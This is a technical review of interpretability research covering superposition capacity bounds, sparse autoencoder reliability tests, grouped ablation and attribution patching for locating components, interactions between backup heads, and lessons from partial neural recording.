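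The required width grows with the square of the number of active features, k, because their interference adds up. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features can together disturb a reading by less than ε. Random directions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so keeping all the overlaps below ε/k requires a width proportional to k²/ε², times a logarithmic factor for the number of pairs. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use a theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applying it to every large group of features shows that many pairs interfere. Some readout must then have substantial interference from at least 2k other features, and at least k of these push it in the same direction, so an input containing those k features produces the error.

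The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so "happy" does not interfere with the reading. A researcher who wants to make an activation represent a cat may therefore need to add a different direction from the one a probe uses.

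A requirement that covers every combination also covers combinations that never occur. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) asks instead how often a linear readout succeeds on a set of k features fixed before the directions are drawn at random. Without noise, the readout meets the error limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ),

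which grows only in proportion to k.

For a numerical case, take 100,000 features with 20 present at once, and let ε be 0.5 and δ be 0.01.

| Decoder | Combinations it must handle | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | all of them | about 88,400 |
| Linear | one fixed in advance, with 99 per cent probability | about 2,690 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | all of them | about 170, times an unknown constant |

By a standard bound on the overlap of random vectors, the first width, 88,400, is enough to keep all 5 billion pairs below ε/k with 99 per cent probability. A better arrangement of directions might need less than either of the first two widths. The third width leaves out the constant in the compressed sensing theorem, so we can't compare it directly with the first two, which include their constants. The first two still differ greatly. At the first width, superposition saves hardly any dimensions over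 giving each of the 100,000 features its own. With five active features instead of 20, that width would drop to about 5,500.

I think the typical case is closer to what matters for a language model, but it assumes that features are independent of the directions that store them, which is not true in real text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps with ordinary sentences but could cause errors in reading "Christmas in July". A 1 per cent failure rate also allows about 1,000 misread activations in every 100,000, and the unusual ones may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to read.

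Iterative decoders reduce interference by subtracting the features they have already found. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the largest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and reads the remainder. In the pentagon with only feature 1 present, the first step finds feature 1 and leaves a remainder of zero, so the false readings of 0.31 disappear. Unlike subtracting a fixed 0.31, this works at any feature strength. With features 1 and 3 present, matching pursuit would still choose feature 2, because iteration can't restore information that the activation lacks.

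### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are present at once. Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which takes many more neurons than storing the same number of features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study tasks such as computing many logical ANDs in parallel, each of which is true when two given input features are both present. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They prove that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features.

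The simplest version of the proof counts weight settings. If a network must be able to put 1,000 features into any given order, depending on its weights, it needs a different weight setting for each of the 1,000! possible orders. Its weights must therefore hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 1,067 weights, which would fit in a single matrix for a layer of 33 neurons. In general, m features need about m log m bits, and a square weight matrix for a layer of n neurons holds a number of bits proportional to n². Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach this limit.

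For a width of 7,168, the width of Kimi K3's residual stream, n²/log₂ n is about 4 million. This estimate leaves out the constant factor and assumes a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight. The bound also applies to whole classes of tasks, so a network that computes one very regular set of features might exceed it. Still, it is a reason to expect that a model's number of weights roughly limits how many features it computes, and that the number of features does not grow exponentially with width. The full list could still be very long. Adler and Shavit cite a 2024 study that found about 12 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers in that study thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

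### When nobody knows the directions

The widths above assume that the decoder knows the feature directions. In a trained network, researchers have to infer both the directions and the strengths from a large collection of activations. This task is called dictionary learning, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c) and ĥ = W_dec z + b,

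and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature of the network, but neither term refers to the network's features.

The sparsity penalty makes latents underestimate the strength of features. If a latent with activation z points exactly along a feature of strength s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. The penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose two features at right angles are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents have a penalty of 2λ, but one latent pointing diagonally between them has a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours adding a latent for the combination to a large dictionary, even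 if the dictionary already has one for each feature.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoid the shrinkage with a TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. They trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 on a widely used scale where deleting the activations scores 0 and leaving them intact scores 100. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, because deleting the activations does so much damage.

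Even perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation by giving each one its own latent, which would reveal no structure.

Encoders like these also have the limits of a linear readout. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout doesn't substantially increase the number of features it can handle in the worst case. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle decode iteratively, so a language model might use features packed too densely for a standard autoencoder to read. He proposes an autoencoder that refines its estimates over several steps.

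Whether the data determine the dictionary depends on how many features are present at once. If only one of the pentagon's five features is present at a time, the activations lie on five rays from the origin. A dictionary with five latents, one active at a time, must then put one latent on each ray. If two features can be present at once, with varying strengths, the activations fill the whole plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can then reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most two latents active, so the data don't show that there are five features.

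When up to k features are active at once, a unique answer requires every set of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, as in compressed sensing. The data must also contain enough different combinations of features at varied strengths. These conditions guarantee that the right dictionary is the unique best one, but not that training will find it.

### What training guarantees about the representation

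The previous argument assumed that activations are weighted sums of features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training would produce such a representation. In the paper's model, each input is an invertible but possibly very complicated function of hidden variables z, which are the true features. The probability of each label depends on the scores W*z, where W* is a fixed matrix. The rank r of W* is the number of independent combinations of features that affect the labels. A network learns to predict the labels by applying a linear readout U to its d-dimensional representation h.

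If d is at least r, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where U ignores the term ν(z). The lowest loss requires the network's probabilities to equal the true ones. Probabilities determine the scores up to a shared constant, so Uh(z) must equal W*z, and the part of h that affects the output must be linear in the features. A network with a complicated nonlinear encoder therefore has to undo the complicated function that produced the input.

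If the network's width d is smaller than r, the number of feature combinations that affect the labels, the network can't reproduce all the scores, and the best compromise is nonlinear except in special cases. Zhou and Klindt tested this with r = 8 and widths from 2 to 10. At widths below 8, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one for all three feature distributions they tried. At widths of 8 or more, both had nearly zero error. Because the threshold is r rather than the number of features, a network could store 100,000 features linearly in 4,000 dimensions if they affect the labels through only 4,000 combinations.

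Linear recovery still leaves the matrix A unknown, so each unit may respond to a mixture of features. Zhou and Klindt prove that extra constraints can remove this ambiguity in two settings. In the first, the numbers of units, features and effective dimensions r are equal. The features follow exponential distributions that depend on the label, the activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations while keeping their variance fixed. Each unit must then represent exactly one feature, up to order and scale.

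If two independent features z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1, the mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41. Its average square is therefore 3, compared with 2 for either feature alone, so representing one feature per unit uses less energy. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, networks with nonnegative outputs slowly aligned their units with single features, while networks with unrestricted outputs kept mixing them.

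The second setting allows more features than dimensions. It requires that d be at least r, that at most k features be present at once, and that any 2k features affect the labels in linearly independent ways. The learned matrix A then maps different k-sparse vectors to different activations, so z is the only k-sparse solution that fits the activation. But finding z requires knowing A, which in practice has to be estimated by dictionary learning.

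The theorems describe the lowest possible loss, and Zhou and Klindt's assumption about the labels may hold only approximately for text. I treat the theorems as an explanation of why linear features could be common, but as a weak reason to expect that a particular sparse autoencoder has found the right ones.

### Tests with planted features

The most direct test is to create activations from known directions and check whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each activation. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the right number of latents and sparsity.

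When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. The other three kinds each recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One found 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as found if its cosine with some latent's direction is above 0.8. In a more realistic version where some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. So two autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well even when one has found several times as many of the true features as the other.

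The test is harsh, though. With 20 features in 100 dimensions, interference on a simple dot product has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If present features have strength 1, roughly 40 absent ones will also have readings above 1, twice the number present. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B were much less crowded, with 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions. The near-perfect TopK result shows that an autoencoder could still learn the directions when the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues found no similar advantage for TopK on real activations.

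### Random dictionaries and random networks

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose learning was heavily restricted. In one, the latents' directions stayed at random values, drawn to match the overall covariance of the activations. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. A third version fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

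| Autoencoder | Fraction of variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on the best single latent | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The evidence supports this, but they also say the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which seems too strong to me. Across the layers and models they tested, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

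The version that came closest was less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start. That leaves plenty of room for learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder in this version was also free to learn when each latent should be active. Fixing the encoder is a stricter control. With the encoder fixed, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 for how well a short description predicted their activity, compared with an average score of 0.90 for the fully trained version.

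One can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the words on which the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise for every token, so that a word had no consistent vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

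The likely explanation, as with probes on untrained networks, is that random layers preserve much of the information in the words. A latent that is active only on the word "Paris" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. So training changes what the autoencoder finds, but the usual description score doesn't reflect this change.

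Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had given more favourable results. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their own smallest models. In another study they cite, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Chess positions may be a better test because useful concepts, such as a fork by a knight, don't correspond to single tokens.

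Gao and colleagues had also argued against judging autoencoders by reconstruction alone. They checked whether single latents could predict the answers in 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, and found that larger dictionaries generally did better. Korznikov and colleagues object that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Repeating the test with random dictionaries of the same sizes would show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

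### Do two training runs find the same features?

If an autoencoder finds the features that a network really has, retraining it from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of two autoencoders trained this way to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. The two autoencoders shared 30 per cent of their latents when each had 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent when each had 32,000 on Pythia-160M. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

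Larger dictionaries agreed less between runs, but longer training improved agreement. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even though TopK had done best with planted features. Many latents that appeared in only one run still had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description isn't evidence that a latent will reappear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

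In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this criticism. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run, which averaged about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure because the two studies used different models and dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

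The stable latents also contributed more to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents and measured the effect on both. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less than half as often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage. The unstable latents responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

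Taken together, however, the unstable latents in different runs occupied similar parts of the activation space, so their directions were not just noise. This is what would happen if the runs had used different axes for the same region. In a plane where several features are often present together, for example, the data may determine the plane but not the directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial example with known features. The GPT-2 result is slightly weaker than it may sound, because the unstable latents spanned a region with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space. Even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of any given direction.

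They also collected the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, so choosing stable latents need not make reconstruction much worse. A stable latent may still not be one of the network's own features, since the same error could occur in every run. For instance, the sparsity penalty would favor the diagonal latent that merges two features, regardless of the starting weights.

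## Can the effects of components be found without testing each one?

A latent that reappears in every training run may still have no influence on what the model writes. Researchers can check by ablating it, but each test takes one run over the data, and a dictionary may have millions of latents. Attention heads are fewer, but Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, still has 1,024 of them (32 in each of 32 layers). Testing every head on 100 maths problems means generating 102,400 answers to study a single capability.

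### Several components in one run

If the effects of heads add up, a run without heads 1 and 2 gives the sum of their effects. Suppose the score drops by 5 points without heads 1 and 2, by 9 without heads 1 and 3, and by 8 without heads 2 and 3. Each head is removed in two of the three runs, so half the total of these drops, 11, is the effect of all three heads together. Subtracting each drop from 11 gives the effect of the head that was left in, which is 3 for head 1, 2 for head 2 and 6 for head 3. This method finds each head's effect without removing any head on its own, but it takes three runs, as many as removing the heads one at a time.

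We need fewer tests when only a few components affect the model's score. Suppose only one of eight attention heads does. Three runs are enough to find it. We remove heads 5 to 8 in the first run, heads 3, 4, 7 and 8 in the second, and the even-numbered heads in the third. If the score drops in only the first and third runs, the head that matters must be number 6.

Estimating the effects of many attention heads from runs that each remove several of them is a sparse recovery problem, y = Ax + w. Each row of A is the mask for one run, with a 1 for every head removed and a 0 for the rest. The vector x holds the effect of each head, y holds the measured change in each run, and w holds the part of y that the summed effects don't predict. If only k of n heads matter and the masks are varied enough, a number of runs proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to estimate x.

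### Five heads out of a thousand

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used grouped runs to look for the heads that a capability depends on. They studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and tested for maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming. To find the maths heads of Llama 3.1 8B, they made 100 runs on 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K test. Each run set the outputs of about 20 heads to zero, and the runs were balanced so that each head was zeroed in about two of them. A Lasso regression then estimated the effect of every head.

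They removed the five heads with the largest estimated effects and tested the model on the full set of problems. For comparison, they also picked five heads in each of two other ways. In the first, they tested each head separately. In the second, which took longer, they removed the most important head, tested all the others again, and repeated this until they had five. The table shows the resulting drops for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. For swearing, the score is the number of swear words relative to the intact model.

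| Capability | Repeated search (5,120 runs) | Each head once (1,024 runs) | Grouped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 runs) |

Removing the five maths heads lowered maths accuracy from 78.5 to 30.1 per cent, but lowered the average on four general tests by only 1.1 points. The 48.4-point drop in the table seems to be high by chance, since the mean drop over several random samples of problems was 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so the effect of the maths heads is clearly real.

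The saving in runs is less certain. Bair and colleagues tried several numbers of runs and several shares of missing heads, then kept the setting that identified the heads whose removal did the most damage. They recommend starting with 100, 200 or 300 runs and three shares. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, which is more than testing each head once. The method saves work only if the settings can be reused for other capabilities or models, but the best settings varied somewhat.

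The grouped runs were also better at finding the most important head than at finding the next four. Their list shared three heads with the list from separate tests for maths, two for code, and only one each for swearing and rhyming. The swearing result still looked good because removing one head alone cut swearing by 81.8 points.

All of this assumes that the effects are roughly additive. Bair and colleagues report no direct test of that assumption and defend it by their overall results, but their own comparison of two searches gives a reason to doubt it. If effects added up exactly, the five heads with the largest separate effects would also do the most damage together, and the repeated search would pick the same five. The two searches agreed on only 7 of 20 heads, and the heads picked by the repeated search did more damage every time. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, especially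 for swearing, where the search used about half of a set of 12 prompts.

### Choosing the size of a change

Setting a head's output to zero is a change of fixed size, but researchers can also push an activation a chosen distance in a chosen direction. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, a preprint by a single author, describes both kinds of measurement with one equation:

y(a) = (1/ε) · average over inputs of [ f(h + εDa) − f(h) ].

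Here h is the activation and f is the output score. Each column of D is the direction for one component, a sets how strongly to change each component, and ε is the overall size of the change. Dividing by ε makes changes of different sizes comparable.

If f is smooth, the result is y(a) = a·x + w, where xᵢ is the effect per unit of a very small change to component i. The error w has three sources:

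|w| ≤ (L/2) · ε · (average of ‖Da‖²) + τ/ε + ν.

L bounds the curvature of f, so the first term covers the nonlinear part of the response, which grows with the size of the change. The second term comes from errors of up to τ in the difference f(h + εDa) − f(h), such as rounding errors. Dividing by a small ε magnifies these errors. The third term, ν, is the sampling error from averaging over a limited number of inputs.

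A change can therefore be too large or too small. Suppose the curvature term is 0.01ε and τ is 0.04. At ε = 2, the curvature and rounding terms are each 0.02, and their sum is at its minimum, 0.04. At ε = 20 the curvature term alone is 0.2, and at ε = 0.2 the rounding term alone is 0.2.

The error also depends on the mask, unlike the noise in a textbook linear problem. Changing more components at once usually moves the activation further, which increases the curvature term. Running the same mask on more inputs reduces ν, but only a different mask adds a new equation.

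Erramilli tested grouped recovery on a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process. The components were 32 combinations of layer and token position, few enough to measure separately as a check. Using 12 grouped measurements, a version of matching pursuit selected four components. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.989 with the separately measured effects, and it predicted the responses to new masks with an R² of 0.935. Ridge regression, which gives every component some effect, needed 32 measurements to reach an R² of 0.933, as many as testing each component separately.

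The conditions were nearly ideal for a sparse method, because the four largest effects made up 98.4 per cent of the total squared size. The count of 12 also appears to leave out the validation measurements used to choose the number of components.

### Estimating all the effects from gradients

If the output score is differentiable, the effects of components can also be estimated without grouped runs. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the score with respect to every component's activation. Attribution patching uses these slopes to approximate activation patching, which tests a component directly by replacing its activation on one input with its activation on a slightly different input, such as the same sentence with another name.

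Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of this approximation. If the activation changes from a to a + δ, the score M changes by

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. For example, if M = a³ and a changes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so the first term gives an estimate of 3. The second term adds another 3, for a total of 6. If we instead take two half-steps and recalculate the slope and second derivative at 1.5, the estimate becomes 6.75. This reduces the error from 1 to ¼, and with K equal steps the error is 1/K².

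Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature therefore made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead compute the second term for the whole network with a Hessian-vector product, which takes one more backward pass and avoids building the matrix H.

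The error measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to predict which of two people receives something.

| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
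| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error, perhaps because the activations changed so much that it overshot. Smaller steps should eventually remove the error altogether, but five of them hardly helped. The response along these paths may be far from smooth, or something other than curvature may cause the difference between the estimates and the direct tests.

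Even a modest error can change which heads appear in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th in the direct test of the name task but only 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit made of the top 20 would have omitted it. The correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the curvature term to the slope estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. A researcher would have to recheck 40 per cent of the components, which still takes less computation than testing them all.

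Erramilli tried a simpler correction on the small transformer from the 32-component test. Real responses to large changes were weaker than the slopes predicted, and the slope estimates explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in responses to new masks. Multiplying every estimate by the same number, fitted to some grouped measurements, raised this to 96.0 per cent, close to the 96.9 per cent explained by a full sparse fit. Eight measurements were enough to reach 94.8 per cent. However, a single multiplier doesn't change the ranking of components, so it could not have corrected the rank of the head that attribution patching placed 27th.

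### When two heads cover for each other

When components can replace one another, single-component scores are misleading, as Ji and colleagues pointed out, and additive maps fail too. Suppose that removing head A or head B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 3. The single tests give each head an effect of 0, so an additive map predicts no effect from removing both, which is wrong by 3. Repeating the single tests on more data makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the prediction. Slopes don't help either, because slightly weakening one head has no effect while the other is intact.

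An additive fit to grouped runs fails less obviously. If each head is independently missing in half of the runs, the best additive fit gives each head an effect of 1.5 and subtracts a constant 0.75. It predicts a drop of 0.75 when one head is missing, although the true drop is 0, and a drop of 2.25 when both are missing. The fit explains two-thirds of the variance, so someone who looked only at that figure might accept it.

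The remedy is a term for the pair. Let a and b be 1 when the corresponding head is missing and 0 otherwise:

drop = x_A·a + x_B·b + Γ·ab.

Four runs, with neither head missing, only A, only B, and both, give x_A = 0, x_B = 0 and Γ = 3.

Testing every pair of components for interactions is difficult because there are so many pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, which is 2,016 for 64 components and 523,776 for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Groups of three can also interact, and the 1,024 heads form about 178 million such groups. Sparse recovery may still be possible if few of the pairs matter. Erramilli built an artificial response with 64 components and four nonzero terms, out of 2,080 possible single and pair terms. With pair terms included, 64 to 72 grouped measurements were enough to find the interacting pairs and predict new responses accurately. Methods without pair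 terms explained less than half of the variance, even with 256 measurements. The artificial response contained no interactions beyond pairs, so the experiment shows that recovery is possible when the assumptions hold, but it didn't test how often they hold.

The masks must also separate the pairs from one another. If A and B are always missing together, then a, b and ab are equal in every run. A drop of 3 could then come from A, B or the pair, which is called aliasing. Two pairs are also aliased if C and D are both missing in exactly the runs where A and B are both missing. Repeating the same masks would not separate them, but adding a run that removes A and B and keeps C would. Masks that can separate single effects may fail to separate pairs, so Erramilli recommends checking the enlarged matrix directly and testing the result on masks with different combinations.

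Masks that remove few heads rarely remove a given pair together. The maths experiment of Bair and colleagues removed each head in about two of 100 runs. With random masks at that rate, a particular pair has only about a 4 per cent chance of being removed together in at least one run, so the experiment would usually miss two heads that compensate for each other. Removing many more heads per run would test more pairs, but it can damage the model so badly that the score is no longer informative about individual heads.

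### Backup heads in GPT-2

Real models do contain heads that can compensate for each other. Earlier researchers identified several groups of heads in GPT-2 small that take part in the name task. In this task, the model reads a sentence where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone, and it should predict "Bob". Three main heads raise the score for "Bob". Eight backup heads can do the same, and become important when the main ones are weakened. Two negative heads lower the scores of names that other heads are already copying.

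Erramilli removed whole groups of heads by replacing their outputs with average values, and measured the change in Bob's logit minus Alice's. Erramilli tested the main and backup heads on one sentence template, but the figures for the main and negative heads are averages over eight templates.

| Groups removed | Separate changes | Sum | Measured change for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and backup | −0.463 and −0.350 | −0.813 | −1.869 |
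| Main and negative | −0.304 and +2.270 | +1.966 | +0.136 |

Removing the backup heads does far more harm once the main heads are gone. Removing the negative heads normally strengthens the model's prediction of "Bob" a great deal, but it hardly matters without the main heads, because the negative heads then have much less evidence for "Bob" to suppress.

Erramilli tested how well different maps predicted the effects of 239 masks, each removing a subset of these 13 heads. An additive map explained 75.2 per cent of the variance. Adding an interaction term for the main and backup groups raised this to only 77.4 per cent, while a term for the main and negative groups raised it to 88.7 per cent. The backup effect is large when both groups are completely absent, but few masks come close to removing both. Interaction terms for all three pairs of groups together reached 90.7 per cent. These terms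 are still incomplete, because removing all three groups at once had an effect beyond the sum of the single and pair effects.

The experiment was much easier than searching an unknown circuit, because earlier work had already identified the 13 heads and divided them into groups. That left three interactions to estimate instead of thousands.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, pair terms made no detectable difference. Erramilli pushed activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The score compared the probabilities of typical refusal openings and typical compliant openings. An additive map with corrections for the size of the push predicted this score with an R² of 0.983 on new prompts and new combinations of pushes. Adding all 28 pair terms left R² at 0.983 or 0.984, depending on rounding, and increased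 the average error by 0.29 per cent. The uncertainty interval for the change in error ran from 3.6 per cent worse to 5.7 per cent better, so a small benefit is still possible.

The Qwen experiment used different components, a different score and a different kind of change, as well as a model of a different size, so the results don't show that larger models are more additive. Its test pushes were of size 0.75, between the sizes 0.5 and 1.0 used for fitting, and their effects are probably easier to predict than those of a much larger push.

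### What the effects depend on

Whether a computation needs pair terms depends partly on how researchers divide the network into components. Erramilli shows this with Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, using a program that detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of components includes the finished detector, an additive map predicts the output perfectly. If the list for the same network includes only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive map explains about half of the variance, and the product of the two explains the rest. Even with unlimited measurements on the second list, researchers would not learn that the network has a single direction for the finished detector.

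The effects also depend on which inputs the score averages over. A head that raises the score by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others has an average effect of zero, although it matters on every prompt. Testing on a narrow set of inputs can also make a head's role seem more specific than it is. When Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in the two smallest Llama models, they found one or two heads that mattered for all three subjects. Removing one of these heads also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test to about chance, but had little effect on most tests in other formats. All the affected tests were multiple-choice, so the heads probably help the model answer questions in that format. If the researchers had used only the biology test, they could easily have concluded that such a head stores dangerous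 knowledge.

They also had to set aside a few heads that nearly every capability depended on. Removing one of these heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths accuracy from 78.5 to 1.2 per cent, and the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning. A large drop in maths accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a head does maths, unless scores on other tasks stay high.

Even an accurate map of effects may leave the mechanism unknown. Bair and colleagues report that the model performed poorly when they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, so these heads, though necessary for the capability, are not sufficient for it. The Qwen map predicts how much a push changes the tendency to refuse, but does not show how the model recognises a harmful request. Several different circuits might also produce the same effects.

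Steering can also appear to work when it uses the wrong direction. Erramilli trained a small transformer on two independent random processes and tried to steer its estimate of the first. Steering with the correct estimate and direction reduced the average squared error from 25.0 to 3.6. Deliberately mixing the two estimates, and mixing their directions to match, reduced it almost as much, to 4.8. However, the mixture changed the model's estimate of the second process about twice as much as correct steering did, which a researcher who measured only the first would have missed.

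## What can be learned from recording only some of the units?

In the steering tests, Erramilli could read and change every activation in the network. Neuroscientists have never had such access to a mammal's brain. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) estimate that the circuits behind complex behaviour contain a million to a billion neurons, while a typical experiment records a few hundred. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1960s, and at that rate they will need another 100 to 200 years to record whole circuits. Neuroscientists have therefore spent longer than researchers in any other field studying what a small sample of units shows about the rest.

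Conclusions drawn from recording only some of a brain's neurons are hard to check, because nobody knows what the unrecorded neurons were doing. In a simulated network, researchers know what every unit is doing, so they can hide most of the units, analyse the rest and compare the result with the full network. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, recommend artificial networks for this reason. Researchers know all of such a network's connections and its whole training history, and can run almost any experiment on it.

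### Why a few hundred neurons may be enough

Suppose a monkey reaches for a target in one of several directions, and we average each neuron's activity over many repetitions of each reach. Each average depends only on the direction of the reach and the time since it began. Together, the averages define a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the point moves over a two-dimensional surface as direction and time vary.

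The surface may bend through many more than two dimensions, but it can't bend arbitrarily fast. In one monkey, the pattern of activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, and a reach lasted 600. Gao and colleagues combine such figures into the neural task complexity,

NTC = C · (L₁ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × … × λ_K),

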